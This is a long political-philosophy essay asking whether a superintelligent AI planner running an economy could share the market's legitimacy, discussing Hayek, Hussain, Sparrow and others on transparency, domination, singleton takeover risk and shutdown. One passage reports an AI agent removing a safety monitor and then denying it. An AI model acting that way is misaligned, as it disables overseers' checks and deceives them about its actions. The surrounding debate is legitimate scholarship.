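In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) objects that nobody holds people to this standard. Judges often have to decide whether to believe a witness partly from how the witness behaves in court, and courts of appeal are reluctant to overrule them. Bank staff may approve a loan because they like the look of the applicant. When people do give reasons, they have often made them up afterwards and sincerely believe them.

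Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by how a thing's parts work together, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday night, it is enough to say that she is saving for a house, without a map of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should have to give explanations at a similar level, and that many already can. For example, an insurer's system might tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people ask machines for more explanation because they wrongly believe that they understand how other people decide.

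Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. One of their examples is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people after a faulty sensor misreported the angle of the Boeing 737 Max and an automatic system pushed the nose down. People most need to know that the design let one broken sensor bring down the aircraft, and they don't learn this from being told that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. Engineers can inspect and change a machine's design far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for what machines do, and should by default demand more transparency from machines than from humans.

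They also argue that some machines have no explanation of the kind Zerilli and colleagues want. A network that recognises dogs in photographs may rely on a quantity such as the seventh power of one pixel's value, divided by the cube of another's, multiplied by the values of several more. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity. Another program can produce a readable approximation, but nobody can check that it is faithful without knowing what the original quantity means.

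Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally opaque, but says they are opaque in different ways. Human minds evolved slowly and work in much the same way everywhere, so the hidden part of a judge's thinking is unlikely to contain anything monstrous. AI systems change quickly and differ greatly from one another, so their hidden workings might be far more dangerous. This is a good reason for caution with a new machine, but Hill accepts that it would be weaker if people had watched one kind of AI for a long time and found it as predictable as a human being.

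Zerilli and colleagues make two concessions that matter more for a planner than for an insurance program. They think transparency standards should rise with the stakes, whoever is deciding, and few decisions have higher stakes than allocating a whole society's resources. They also say a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because regulators should then try to get the best out of AI. A superintelligent planner good enough to satisfy step 4 would probably meet that description, so even the leading critics of the double standard might hold the planner to stricter rules than any human official.

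These arguments all compare machines with people, but comparing machines with markets strengthens the charge of a double standard in one way. A judge gives reasons, even if they are not the real ones, whereas no one can report the belief or aim behind the fall in the typesetter's wage, because there is none. A planner held to the market's standard rather than the judge's would not have to explain its decisions at all, so even an incomprehensible network could meet it.

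Yet the charge of a double standard also becomes easier to answer. People ask judges for reasons because judges decide things, but nobody decided that the typesetter should earn 12, so they don't ask the market for reasons. Someone who demands reasons from a planner but not from a market may be applying the same standard to both, namely that whoever makes a decision owes an explanation to those it affects. To prove this unfair, a defender of the planner needs a separate argument that the planner makes no decisions in the relevant sense, because the charge already assumes that it doesn't.

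### What would have to be true of the planner

The argument depends on no one having authored the planner's outcomes. Engineers could build the planner without ever choosing that the three tin buyers should go without. They might set a general goal and train it on records of what millions of people bought and sold, so that its allocations reflected all those people's choices. But in *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi points out that while language models take in what human minds have produced, markets and states "actually run on human beings". In the tin market, each of the three buyers looked at the price and stopped buying. Under the planner, their past choices would be data, and the planner would settle who got the tin. Whether anyone authored that outcome depends on whether the planner counts as somebody.

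That depends on whether the planner has a will. Sparks and Jayaram mention in a footnote that people could reasonably blame a highly advanced AI that had something equivalent to a will, but they set the possibility aside as remote. If such an AI governed, their first reason for welcoming automation would fail too. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that even a friendly superintelligence would be people's master. A defender could answer that the planner merely calculates, like the computer that Lange thought could solve the equations of a socialist economy. This is plausible if people have already told it how to rank every outcome. But nobody can do that in advance for a whole society, so the planner would often have to decide for itself which outcomes matter more, and it would be less like a calculator the more it did so.

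Finally, the case requires that good performance can substitute for understanding. The best support for this comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that people can judge such an authority by its record without following its reasoning. Patients judge good doctors in much this way. Rost adds that Raz's view applies only where people can assess the record independently, which becomes difficult when the authority is far more capable than they are. Rost also cites David Estlund's warning against the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistaken belief that knowing better entitles someone to rule.

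Others reject the substitution outright. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, holds that power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can recognise it as rightfully exercised, so opacity is a defect however accurate the system is. The United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* holds that a statistically optimal decision can be unjust if nobody can explain it, contest it or answer for it. If these standards applied to every outcome, markets would fail them too. But Abiri asks mainly that the governing framework be public and justified by reasons that ordinary people can understand. The law of property and contract can meet that demand even when nobody can explain a particular price. A planner might also meet it if its goals and limits were public and people could verify that it kept to them.

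Performance is hard to verify even among human beings. Farrell and Shalizi describe how China's leaders judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and how the officials learned to manipulate the figures. An AI planner in charge of a whole economy would probably compile most of the statistics on its own performance. Its record is supposed to make understanding it unnecessary, but people would have to take that record on trust unless they had some other way to check it.

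## The case that a single planner cannot claim the market's legitimacy

Critics of the argument from markets can agree that people are right to put up with outcomes they cannot explain. They object to step 5, the claim that nobody would choose who loses under the planner. The market was acceptable because no one's will governed its outcomes. If the planner does choose who loses, its will governs them, so the typesetter sent to the warehouse has a complaint against the planner that he did not have against the market. Whether the critics are right depends on which features of the market a superintelligent planner could share.

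### Foresight and impartiality

In a market, nobody picks the overall result. When the price of tin rises to 67 and a buyer drops out, nobody has judged that buyer's plans unworthy. Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* that the only obstacle in such cases is that other people want the same materials. But a planner has to decide how many pigs farmers should rear, how many buses should run and which coal mines should stay open. Hayek thought no principle fixed in advance could settle such questions, so the planner has to weigh some people's interests against others' each time.

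Hayek argued that a state that could foresee everything precisely could hardly act at all and remain impartial, and the same problem would face a superintelligence that tried to choose rules impartially. To be impartial, he wrote, is "to have no answer to certain questions", the kind people settle by tossing a coin if they have to decide them. For example, a legislature choosing between two rules about late deliveries can choose on general merits if it cannot tell whom either rule will hurt. But if a planner can predict that the first rule will bankrupt a foundry in the north and the second a shipyard in the south, then in choosing a rule it also chooses which of them goes bankrupt.

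Hayek's later concession about omniscience suggests that a ruler's knowledge counts in the ruler's favour, but in 1944 he argued that the same knowledge forces a ruler to take sides. Both can be true, but together they create a problem for the argument from markets. A planner that predicts better is more likely to coordinate people well, as step 4 requires, but it is then less plausible that nobody chose the losers, as step 5 requires.

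Hayek's standard of impartiality is stricter than the one applied to judges, who usually know who will suffer from a ruling and can still apply the law without favouring either side. A planner could be impartial in this ordinary sense if it ignored names and followed a formula, but the formula would have to set how much a foundry worker's job counts against a shipyard worker's. Elected governments also estimate who will gain and lose from a tax before they pass it. Hayek admitted that even factory laws have foreseeable effects on particular people, and that his distinction blurs as those effects become the reason for the law. On this point a planner differs from an ordinary government only in degree, though the difference could be very large.

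The law behind a market also consists of general rules. Hayek compared such rules to the Highway Code, which governs how people drive on any road, and planning to ordering people where to go. A planner could perhaps confine itself to general rules, but then it would no longer decide who does what, which is its role in the argument from markets.

### Having somewhere else to go

If one warehouse turns the typesetter away, he can try another. Hayek thought an authority directing the whole economy would be the most powerful monopolist conceivable. Such an authority would control the typesetter's alternatives as well as what it offered him.

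*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) supports him. It argues that an arbitrary decision by an algorithm is usually not a moral concern in itself, but becomes one when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data. One person may then lose a broad range of opportunities for no good reason.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in five, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten rely on a single program with the same error rate, the chance is one in five. Good applicants get two wrongful rejections on average in both cases, but with the shared program the same people get all of them. A superintelligent planner would presumably make far fewer mistakes. But if it misjudged one good applicant in a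 thousand and offered no second chance, it would still shut about ten thousand times as many people out of work as the ten employers would.

Real employers' mistakes are not independent. If all ten share a prejudice, the applicant cannot find work in a market either. Hayek's answer was that a member of a small racial or religious minority who owns nothing is freer if other members own property, and so can offer work, than if everyone has a nominal share in common property. This gives some protection, but only to minorities that have acquired property.

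Errors in a market also tend to stay local, though a banking panic shows that some do not. If one manager overrates a candidate, one firm suffers, and its rivals may judge better. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each would otherwise use. Suppose Ann would produce 10 for an employer, Ben 8 and Carl nothing. A program always ranks Ann first but wrongly puts Carl second. Human managers always rank Carl last, but one time in ten they rank Ben above Ann. A firm hiring alone gets 10 with the program, compared with an average of 9.8 with a manager. But if two firms hire one person each and both use the program, they get Ann and Carl, who produce 10 in total. Two managers using their own judgement would hire Ann and Ben, who produce 18. A single planner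 might discover its mistake about Carl, but there would be no other employer whose choices could reveal it.

The same concentration makes a takeover by the wrong people much more serious. In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, Drago and Laine (2025) warn against a "singleton", a single superintelligent system or committee with total control over the world. They call it a single point of failure and think it would probably fall to a dictator sooner or later. That prediction is hard to test, but someone who seizes the planner plainly gains much more than someone who seizes one tin mine.

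### Control of the means

Hayek thought people would not remain free in the things they care about more if a planner ran economic life, and that supposing they would was the central mistake in defending planning. Almost everyone wants money for what it buys, such as food, books, travel or a child's education, and money lets them decide which of these to go without. A household that loses 10 of its 100 a week can give up whatever matters to it least, perhaps the cinema. If it received rations instead, whoever set them would decide what it lost, and might cut the books and leave the cinema tickets.

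Hayek concluded that an authority with sole control of the means "must also determine which ends are to be served". He had used very similar words in 1939. *Bonus quotation of the day* (DBx, 2022) quotes that earlier passage and adds that the danger begins before full socialism, since a state controls more of people's ends as it controls more of their resources. If that is right, the objection also applies, more weakly, to a planner that runs only housing or medicine.

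Hayek thought that paying people in money and letting them spend it as they liked would hardly reduce the planner's power, because the planner would still control what there is to buy. Its power over work would matter even more, because a job takes up so much of a person's life and often determines where they live and who they live among. Hayek imagined a frail boy who badly wants a job that his weakness makes difficult. In a competitive market, he can offer to start at low pay and prove himself later. If an authority fixes the pay and picks candidates by an objective test, the strength of his wish counts for very little.

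Part of this complaint applies only to a clumsy planner. Hayek expected the authority to sort people into a few interchangeable categories because it could not manage the task otherwise. A superintelligence might know exactly how much the boy wants the job and take account of it, but it would still have to decide whether his wish outweighs the inconvenience to everyone he would slow down. Hayek gave similar examples from public spending, such as higher wages for nurses against more services for the sick, or more milk for children against better wages for farm workers. He thought only a complete ranking of everybody's wants could settle them all. A market settles them largely by what people can afford, which may be a bad way to do it, but nobody in the market has to adopt a ranking and impose it on everyone else.

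Hayek argued that planning creates a new power rather than transferring to the state one that rich owners already have. Each of the ten employers can refuse the typesetter one job, but only someone who owned all ten firms could keep him out of work. *The Constitution of Liberty* describes the same kind of power on a smaller scale. Hayek held that charging a high price for a service is not normally coercion. According to Mises Daily, one of his examples was a famous artist who will paint a portrait only for a very large fee. But the owner of the only spring in an oasis can coerce people who settled there expecting to buy water at a reasonable price if the other springs then dried up, because they have to do whatever the owner demands. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* notes that Hayek treated such cases as rare. A planner that controlled all production would have the spring owner's power over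 water, food, housing and work at once.

Mises Daily argues that it is wrong to call even the spring's owner coercive, since the owner only refuses to trade. Someone who takes this view could object to how the planner acquired its resources but not to its refusing people food. Few people would accept that conclusion, and a defender of the planner should not rely on it, because doing so would mean giving up the claim that the planner resembles a competitive market.

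### Who writes the planner's aims

Hayek predicted that people in a planned society would stop trying to foresee changes in the market and instead try to influence whoever was in charge. An AI might be immune to flattery and bribes, but the people who choose its aims would not be, and for today's systems those people are easy to identify. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, released in October 2026, describes the Model Spec as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave. The update groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to use these values to exercise good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

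According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets its boundaries and trains models to respect them, while developers and users direct the models within those boundaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found several changes of priority. For instance, OpenAI had moved the control of side effects from the highest level of the Spec to a level that users can override, and had cut back passages on loving humanity and being curious. Mowshowitz regretted both changes. People can dispute these changes with OpenAI because it decided to make them, whereas nobody decided that tin should cost 67.

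Contract law leaves people to choose their own goals, while a planner directs everybody towards its own. This weakens the defender's reply that legislatures write contract law without being responsible for every price. The planner would also know in detail what pursuing its goals meant for each person. Its makers might never have heard of the typesetter, but they would have set the standard by which it decided what his livelihood was worth.

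Instructions to minimise harm and support human agency would also leave a planner to make every trade-off that its makers had not written down. Mowshowitz observes that the Spec's five values frequently conflict. Hayek raised the same objection to planners who promised "greater equality". A rule of complete equality would tell a planner how to divide things, but a rule of greater equality would leave the planner to decide almost every case between particular people.

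Training may also fail to give a model the aims its makers wrote down. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An outcome has an author if something selects it and can impose it, even if the aims behind it arose by accident. Nobody designed the upbringing and ancestry that gave a human dictator his ambitions, but his decrees are still his. The same would be true of a planner that formed its own aims in training and used them to allocate a society's resources. Some philosophers would still deny that a machine can intend anything, and how much that matters is a separate dispute, but the planner would be choosing on behalf of everyone, which no trader in a market does.

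A planner that instead adopted the population's aims would still have to combine the aims of people who disagree. Mowshowitz quotes a passage of the Spec under which a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. A model that fully followed the Spec would therefore not appoint itself as planner. Someone would have to give it the job and tell it whose wishes should prevail when they conflict, and that person or body would determine much of what followed.

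### A friendly master

So far the case against the planner has assumed that its choices might be bad for someone. Robert Sparrow's argument that even a friendly superintelligence would be people's master does not depend on this. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once remarked that, if people were lucky, intelligent machines might keep them as pets, and Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He relies on Pettit's account of freedom. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in numbered premises, which come to this:

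1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them, even if it never interferes.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Even wise and kind interference is arbitrary in Pettit's sense if the people affected do not control it. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time.

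Most of the dispute concerns premise 4. Sparrow argues that a government that listens to its citizens is compatible with their freedom only if they can stop it when it fails to persuade them, and that their final safeguard is the ability to overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence that could outwit them, even if it asked what they wanted and acted only after listening. Sparrow also doubts that engineers could make an AI incapable of wanting to harm anyone, and is unsure whether such a machine would still be an agent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

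This argument separates the planner from the market more sharply than Hayek's does. All ten tin buyers depend on the planner's continued goodwill, whereas in the market the buyer with a limit of 60 does not depend on anybody's, at least while there are many sellers.

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne derives God's perfect goodness from these attributes. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove him. So if Sparrow's argument is sound, people should also want God not to exist. Anyone who would welcome God's existence, whether or not they believe in it, has to reject one of the premises.

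Luck rejects the first, at least as it stands. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten it. Luck thinks an AI that could act against human interests would be better than one that never could, because it would stop this destruction, although it would also dominate people. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because removing that power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while someone is able to interfere but would do so only when that was right.

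This is a good answer to premise 1 if the premise means that freedom outweighs everything else. But Luck accepts that a friendly AI would still dominate people. He defends the AI as the right kind of dominator, whereas Hayek defended the market because it has no dominator. Someone who adopts Luck's defence therefore cannot rely on the argument from markets and needs to show that the planner deserves its power.

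His examples do little to show that. An AI that prevents the slaughter of other civilizations is stopping some people from harming others, which people already expect the police to do. It doesn't need to decide where the typesetter works. Parents have much wider powers, but those powers end when children grow up, and courts can remove children from abusive parents. Luck acknowledges that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Gheaus also wants parents to use the least dominating arrangement that still gives children proper care. By that standard, a planner would have no claim to rule if a market with a decent welfare state could do nearly as well.

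Another weakness of the comparison with God is that God is good by definition in Swinburne's account, whereas engineers would have to make an AI good and then find out whether they had succeeded. Luck says he is not especially confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent, but he hopes he would not begrudge its existence if it were.

### Authority that does not come from markets

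A planner might still claim legitimacy on the same grounds as courts and parliaments, which don't rely on any likeness to markets. They choose outcomes for people and impose them, but they claim authority because voters or their representatives set them up, people can challenge their decisions, and those who run them can be removed. Sparrow's argument depends on people being unable to remove the AI, so it would fail against a planner that they really could shut down. OpenAI's Model Spec already requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, but for now OpenAI's models do not fully follow it, and if a company controlled the shutdown, everyone else would depend on that company.

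Hayek would not have accepted a vote as enough to make a planner legitimate. He pointed out that Hitler may have obtained unlimited powers by strictly constitutional means, and wrote that a democracy can in this way "set up the most complete despotism imaginable". A right to remove the planner would help only if other institutions could take over the supply of food, electricity and medicine at short notice. If the planner had run everything well for twenty years, there might be nobody else who knew how to do so.

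## The case that markets themselves need a justification

The argument from markets and the objections to it both depend on the assumption that people are right to accept the market. Hussain (2023), a philosopher at the University of Toronto, challenged that assumption in *Living with the Invisible Hand*. He thought that markets govern people much as states do and therefore have to meet similar standards of justification. If so, step 2 of the argument from markets holds only for markets that meet those standards, and a defender of the planner cannot simply assume that the market is justified.

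Hussain died in 2021 before finishing the book. Ripstein and a fellow editor completed it from drafts and notes, using only Hussain's own sentences, as Ripstein explains in *Introduction* (2025), which opens a symposium on the book. The book's criticism of markets is therefore more complete than its proposals for reforming them.

### Governing without commands

Hussain agreed with Hayek that no other institution is as good as the market at organising production efficiently, which means leaving no change that would make someone better off and nobody worse off. But he did not think this settled whether people should live under it, just as a philosopher king may not rule people merely because they would be better off. Drawing on Immanuel Kant, he held that institutions must allow citizens to respect one another as free people, each entitled to act on their own judgement. A government that makes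 laws without regard for public opinion does not meet this requirement. Hussain thought a market might not meet it either, because it can draw people into a pattern of work and consumption whatever they think of the pattern. He called such a system "judgment-bypassing" and potentially authoritarian.

Hussain used two examples to show how people can be controlled without receiving orders, which is why a market might be called authoritarian even though it gives none.

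In the first, three mice live in an enormous maze with doors that a scientist opens and closes from a control desk. Each mouse always has at least two ways to go, yet by working the doors in the right sequence, the scientist makes the mice run into each other at regular intervals. Hussain concluded that this pattern comes mainly from whatever keeps changing the mice's options, rather than from the choices they make among them. He thought changes in prices and wages open and close doors for people in a similar way. When tin rises from 50 to 67, a door closes for a buyer whose limit is 60. In a market, each person's purchases alter everyone else's options, so nobody sits at a control desk, but Hussain held that the control is still real and is spread throughout the system.

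The second example shows how people can control each other's behavior. A gym teacher who wants his students to run sets up a soccer match and promises the winners higher grades, instead of ordering them to run the length of the field. If a student stands still, an opponent attacks, and the student has to give chase or risk losing. Everyone ends up running as much as the teacher wanted, whether or not they see any value in running. Hussain thought a worker who slows down is in the same position, because other people will work harder to take the job.

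The teacher chose soccer because it makes students run. Hussain argued that governments similarly maintain the laws of property, contract, corporations and competition because together these laws make the economy efficient, and that governments adjust them when they no longer do. Hayek also accepted that people may deliberately make the rules of a grown order. But he resisted Hussain's conclusion that a society that keeps rules for the pattern they produce has to justify the pattern as well as the rules.

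Franklin-Hall (2025), in *Freedom and the Invisible Hand*, doubts that the market is much like the maze. The scientist's goal has nothing to do with what the mice want, and their choices don't seem to serve any goals of their own. Efficiency, however, consists in people getting more of what they want. The tin buyer who drops out at 67 would rather spend the money on something else. Franklin-Hall thinks the charge of manipulation would be more plausible against a planner who set prices to make people live by the planner's values. He also distinguishes the soccer match from an order. A student who obeys an order to run sets aside his own view of whether running is worthwhile, but a student who chases an opponent is working out for himself what he has to do to win.

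These objections weaken the maze example more than the match example. The maze needs a scientist with purposes of his own, so it resembles a planned economy more than a market. The match correctly shows that people in a market can put each other under heavy pressure without any of them wanting to.

### What prices leave out

One of Hussain's two main complaints about prices was that they hide why the pattern of work is changing. He imagined car workers who see factory jobs disappearing while jobs in health care multiply. The change is efficient if people are driving less and spending more on new treatments. But foreign manufacturers may instead be undercutting the factory by exploiting weak environmental and labour standards, so that the low price of their cars leaves out costs that other people bear. The workers face the same falling wages either way, and they can't tell from prices which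 explanation is right.

Hayek thought the price system was strong partly because buyers and sellers don't need to know why prices change. Hussain replied that they are also citizens, who have to judge whether the economy is working as it should. A worker can choose between a factory job and a hospital job by comparing the wages, but to decide how to vote on trade rules, he needs to know why the wages changed. Franklin-Hall adds that people who have lost their jobs want to know whether the system has treated them fairly or whether others have rigged it at their expense. He compares the market to a government that needs some secrecy to operate, but whose secrecy also stops the public from seeing what trade-offs it makes.

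Hussain also complains that prices respond poorly to considerations such as fairness, the environment and human rights. Suppose a scientist at a drug company discovers a flaw in its safety tests. The company ought to hold the drug back and test it again. But customers usually can't tell from a drug's price how carefully it was tested, so they will buy it regardless, and a company that spends time and money on more tests puts itself at a disadvantage.

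Hussain did not conclude that people should abolish markets. He thought a system may bypass people's judgement if it does what they would have good reason to do themselves, and Hodgson (2025), in *Patterns, Prices, and Powers*, sets out his three conditions for this:

- *Reason sensitivity.* The system responds to everything that matters in the part of life it organises, which in an economy includes more than efficiency.
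- *Transparency.* Citizens can see in general terms what pattern they are part of, and can judge whether it is reasonable.
- *Trustworthiness.* Citizens have good grounds for believing that the system is justified, even where they cannot check every detail.

To meet these conditions, Hussain proposed what he called intermediated capitalism. Workers would have representatives on company boards, as they do in Germany, and associations of owners, workers, consumers and environmental groups would agree on the rules of competition in each industry. He thought regulation from outside would always come too late. Uber and Lyft changed the taxi trade faster than regulators could respond, and once a farmer has planted a genetically modified crop, the wind may carry its seeds into other fields.

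### Which flaws belong to markets

Franklin-Hall separates the problems in the drug company's case because they need different remedies. Customers cannot see how safe the drug is, its price does not reflect the company's duty to test it, and the company loses out to competitors if it waits. Each problem can occur without the others. The soccer players are under pressure although they can see why they have to run. Coffee drinkers face little pressure, so a reliable label lets them pay extra for coffee from growers who treat their workers well, even though the ordinary price does not reflect that treatment. But a label would do little for the head of an oil company who thinks further drilling is wrong, because if she refuses to drill, her board may replace her or a rival may drill instead.

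Heath (2025), in *Hussain on the Market*, doubts that these are criticisms of markets. He calls a complaint about an economic system a "kvetch" if every feasible alternative would have the same flaw. Any large division of labour will be partly opaque to the people in it. The Soviet economy needed more than a thousand sizes and grades of ball bearing, and no passenger wants to know the name of everyone who helped a flight arrive on time. These problems also arise where there are no prices. University departments, for example, each know things the others don't and make decisions that cause trouble for the others. Heath thinks Hussain's industry associations would behave the same way.

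Heath's most telling example concerns the father of the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen, who lost his job as a dress cutter at 69 because the factory had too little work. Cohen blamed the market for treating people as disposable. Heath answers that in any economy where people make dresses for others, demand for dresses may fall, and somebody will then have to do different work. The cutter might get kinder treatment in a socialist economy, but he would have no guarantee of keeping his job.

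Heath shows that nobody can reasonably demand complete transparency, but Hussain asked only that citizens be able to judge the general pattern. The car workers could learn most of what they need from a good investigation of foreign labour standards, without knowing why each customer bought a particular car. Heath would reply that Hussain would struggle to accept an approximation, because he presented his conditions as strict requirements of mutual respect. That is a fair criticism of Hussain's theory, but someone could drop the strictness and still think that a more transparent market is easier to justify.

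Heath replies that only full centralisation would remove the features Hussain dislikes, and he assumes that full centralisation is highly undesirable. The comparison with a superintelligent planner complicates this reply, because such a planner would be a form of full centralisation. If it worked well, a defender could say that what used to be kvetches were now real criticisms of the market, since there was an alternative without the same flaws.

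Heath's own standard would make this hard to establish. He lists six things socialists have wanted from an economy: efficiency, equality, progress, personal freedom, an absence of harsh coercion, and solidarity. A proposal that does unacceptably badly on any of them counts as infeasible, however well it does on the rest. A planner that made everyone rich by telling them where to work would fail on personal freedom. Centralisation also wouldn't guarantee transparency, since citizens might still be unable to understand the planner's decisions.

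### The powers that law creates

Hodgson thinks Hussain put too much weight on the idea that markets bypass people's judgement. Courts and constitutions also bypass it, and a large society could not function if each person had a veto over its institutions. The three conditions apply to a legal system as much as to an economy. Hodgson would instead base the case on the powers that market institutions give to particular people.

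Hodgson gives the example of someone who cannot earn a living as a poet. If nobody likes poetry, the poet has little to complain about. But suppose a Mr Moneybags, who dislikes poetry, has nearly all the money, so that the poet's working life depends on his taste alone. An equal distribution of wealth would remove that problem but might leave a milder one, since thousands of people's trivial purchases can still determine what someone else has to do for eight hours a day, 250 days a year. Hodgson thinks people in this position may have a claim to better welfare benefits, more retraining and a wider choice of decent jobs than an unregulated market would provide, though he does not think everyone has a right to be paid for their favourite work.

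Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, had traced such powers back to the law a century earlier. His *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) responded to the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to keep out of most economic affairs. Hale answered that it was already deeply involved. When a government protects property, it prevents violence, but it also forces everyone except the owner to leave the thing alone, even if they would have taken it peacefully. Someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is paying the owner to lift the legal ban on taking it.

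Hale then considered a worker with no property. Property law forbids him to eat any existing food, because other people own it. He can't grow his own or make something to sell, because other people also own the land and the machines. Unless an owner is generous, the worker has to work for wages or starve, and Hale concluded that the law of property puts him in this position. Workers can also put pressure on owners by threatening to quit. Each person's income therefore depends on how much pressure they can put on others and how much others can put on them, and the law determines much of that.

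Suppose a labourer's work is worth 20 a week to the only employer in the area, and the two of them split the gain from agreeing equally. If the labourer has nothing else to live on, the gain is 20 and he gets 10. Now suppose the law changes to let people farm idle land, where he could grow food worth 10 a week. Taking the job means giving up that food, so the gain is only 10. His wage is now 15, which is 10 to replace the food plus half the gain. The change in property law has raised his wage by half, even though no official set it.

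Hale did not think that calling something coercive meant condemning it. He thought nearly all incomes, including workers' wages, come partly from coercion, and that no legal system could avoid this. He wanted people to stop treating the existing distribution of income as a natural starting point that only taxes disturb. If a streetcar conductor hands one passenger $4.95 and another five cents, it looks unfair until one learns that the first paid with a five-dollar bill and the second with a dime. Hale thought people make the same mistake when they compare what the rich and the poor pay in tax without asking what the law first enabled each of them to collect.

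Hayek would probably have objected to the word "coercion". According to *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*, he held that the terms a person sets for a service do not coerce others as long as the service is not crucial to their existence or to what they most value. One employer among many is not crucial in this way. If several employers compete for the labourer, his wage will rise towards 20 whether or not he can farm. But if there are more labourers than jobs, his wage will fall towards what he could live on without the job, which depends heavily on the law. Competition therefore answers Hale's argument only when employers have to compete for labourers.

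Hayek could also have said that lawmakers who write general rules do not decide what any particular person will earn. This is true, but they do choose the rules, so market outcomes are partly their doing. If a gym teacher decides to grade students on the result of a soccer game, a student who is bound to do badly at soccer can reasonably ask why her grade should depend on it.

One reply is that property is a natural right, which the state merely protects. Love (2025), in *Freedom, Democracy, and Economic Rights*, thinks Hussain never properly answered this view. Dating greatly affects people's lives, but voters have no right to run it, because individuals are entitled to decide whom they date. If people had the same kind of right to their property, the market might be equally beyond public control. Love sets out a Kantian view on which they have no such right. Claiming a field obliges everyone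 else to keep off it, and no one may impose that obligation alone, so citizens have to settle the rules of ownership together as equals. On this view, citizens would keep the right to set these rules even if exercising it made them considerably poorer, so a planner could not take over the rules merely by promising greater abundance.

### Harms that people can foresee

Heath quotes Hayek's admission that the market's distribution of benefits and burdens would often be "very unjust" if someone had deliberately allocated them to particular people. The British political philosopher Raymond Plant argued that the lack of intent is not a sufficient defence, because people are also responsible for harms they can foresee and prevent. We can easily predict that people who enter the market with little money or education will mostly do worse than others, even if we can't predict which typesetter will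 lose his trade. Plant thought that citizens who know this, and could change the rules, share responsibility for the result and can ask whether it is just.

Plant's argument needs only predictions about groups, which insurers make every day, so it would not help Hayek to reply that nobody can foresee how a particular person will fare. A better reply is that people are often entitled to cause harm that they foresee. A baker who opens a shop opposite another baker knows that the older shop will lose customers, and does nothing wrong. This is true, but the baker can defend herself by pointing to a rule that allows both of them to compete. The people who maintain the rule have to defend it in some other way, for example by showing that even those who lose under it have better prospects than they would under a different rule.

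Hayek's worry about officials judging what each person deserves counts against some remedies, such as a board that adjusts wages case by case, but not against the guaranteed minimum income he supported.

### The standard a planner would have to meet

If markets need a public justification, they are no precedent for accepting a system just because it works, even though nobody can explain its results. People should accept markets only under certain conditions, and a planner that relied on the comparison with markets would have to meet those conditions too.

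Even if people put up with existing markets that don't meet Hussain's conditions, as a defender of the planner might point out, they aren't committed to accepting a planner that doesn't meet them either. A tenant who lives with a leaking roof because she can't find anywhere better need not accept the same leak in a house that someone is about to build for her.

Hussain's account partly helps the defender. A planner could directly consider things that prices overlook, such as a drug company's unfinished tests or the treatment of workers abroad. It could also spare the head of the oil company a choice between her conscience and her job. It might therefore do much better than any market on reason sensitivity. But it would have to decide how much each consideration should count, and Hussain wanted the economy to respect citizens' own judgement about such things. If the planner relied on its own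 judgement instead, it would bypass theirs more completely than prices do.

Hodgson's concern with powers raises a greater difficulty. He distinguishes the powers of legislators who maintain the market, of officials such as central bankers who supervise it, of chief executives, and of ordinary buyers and workers. Different people now hold these powers, and each group can limit the others. A planner that allocated all resources and tasks would take over most of these powers. Hodgson finds in Hussain's proposals the principle that a society should prevent, or dilute from the start, any power it will be unable to control once that power exists. Hussain had chief executives in mind, but the principle applies far more strongly to a machine that could outwit everyone who tried to restrain it.

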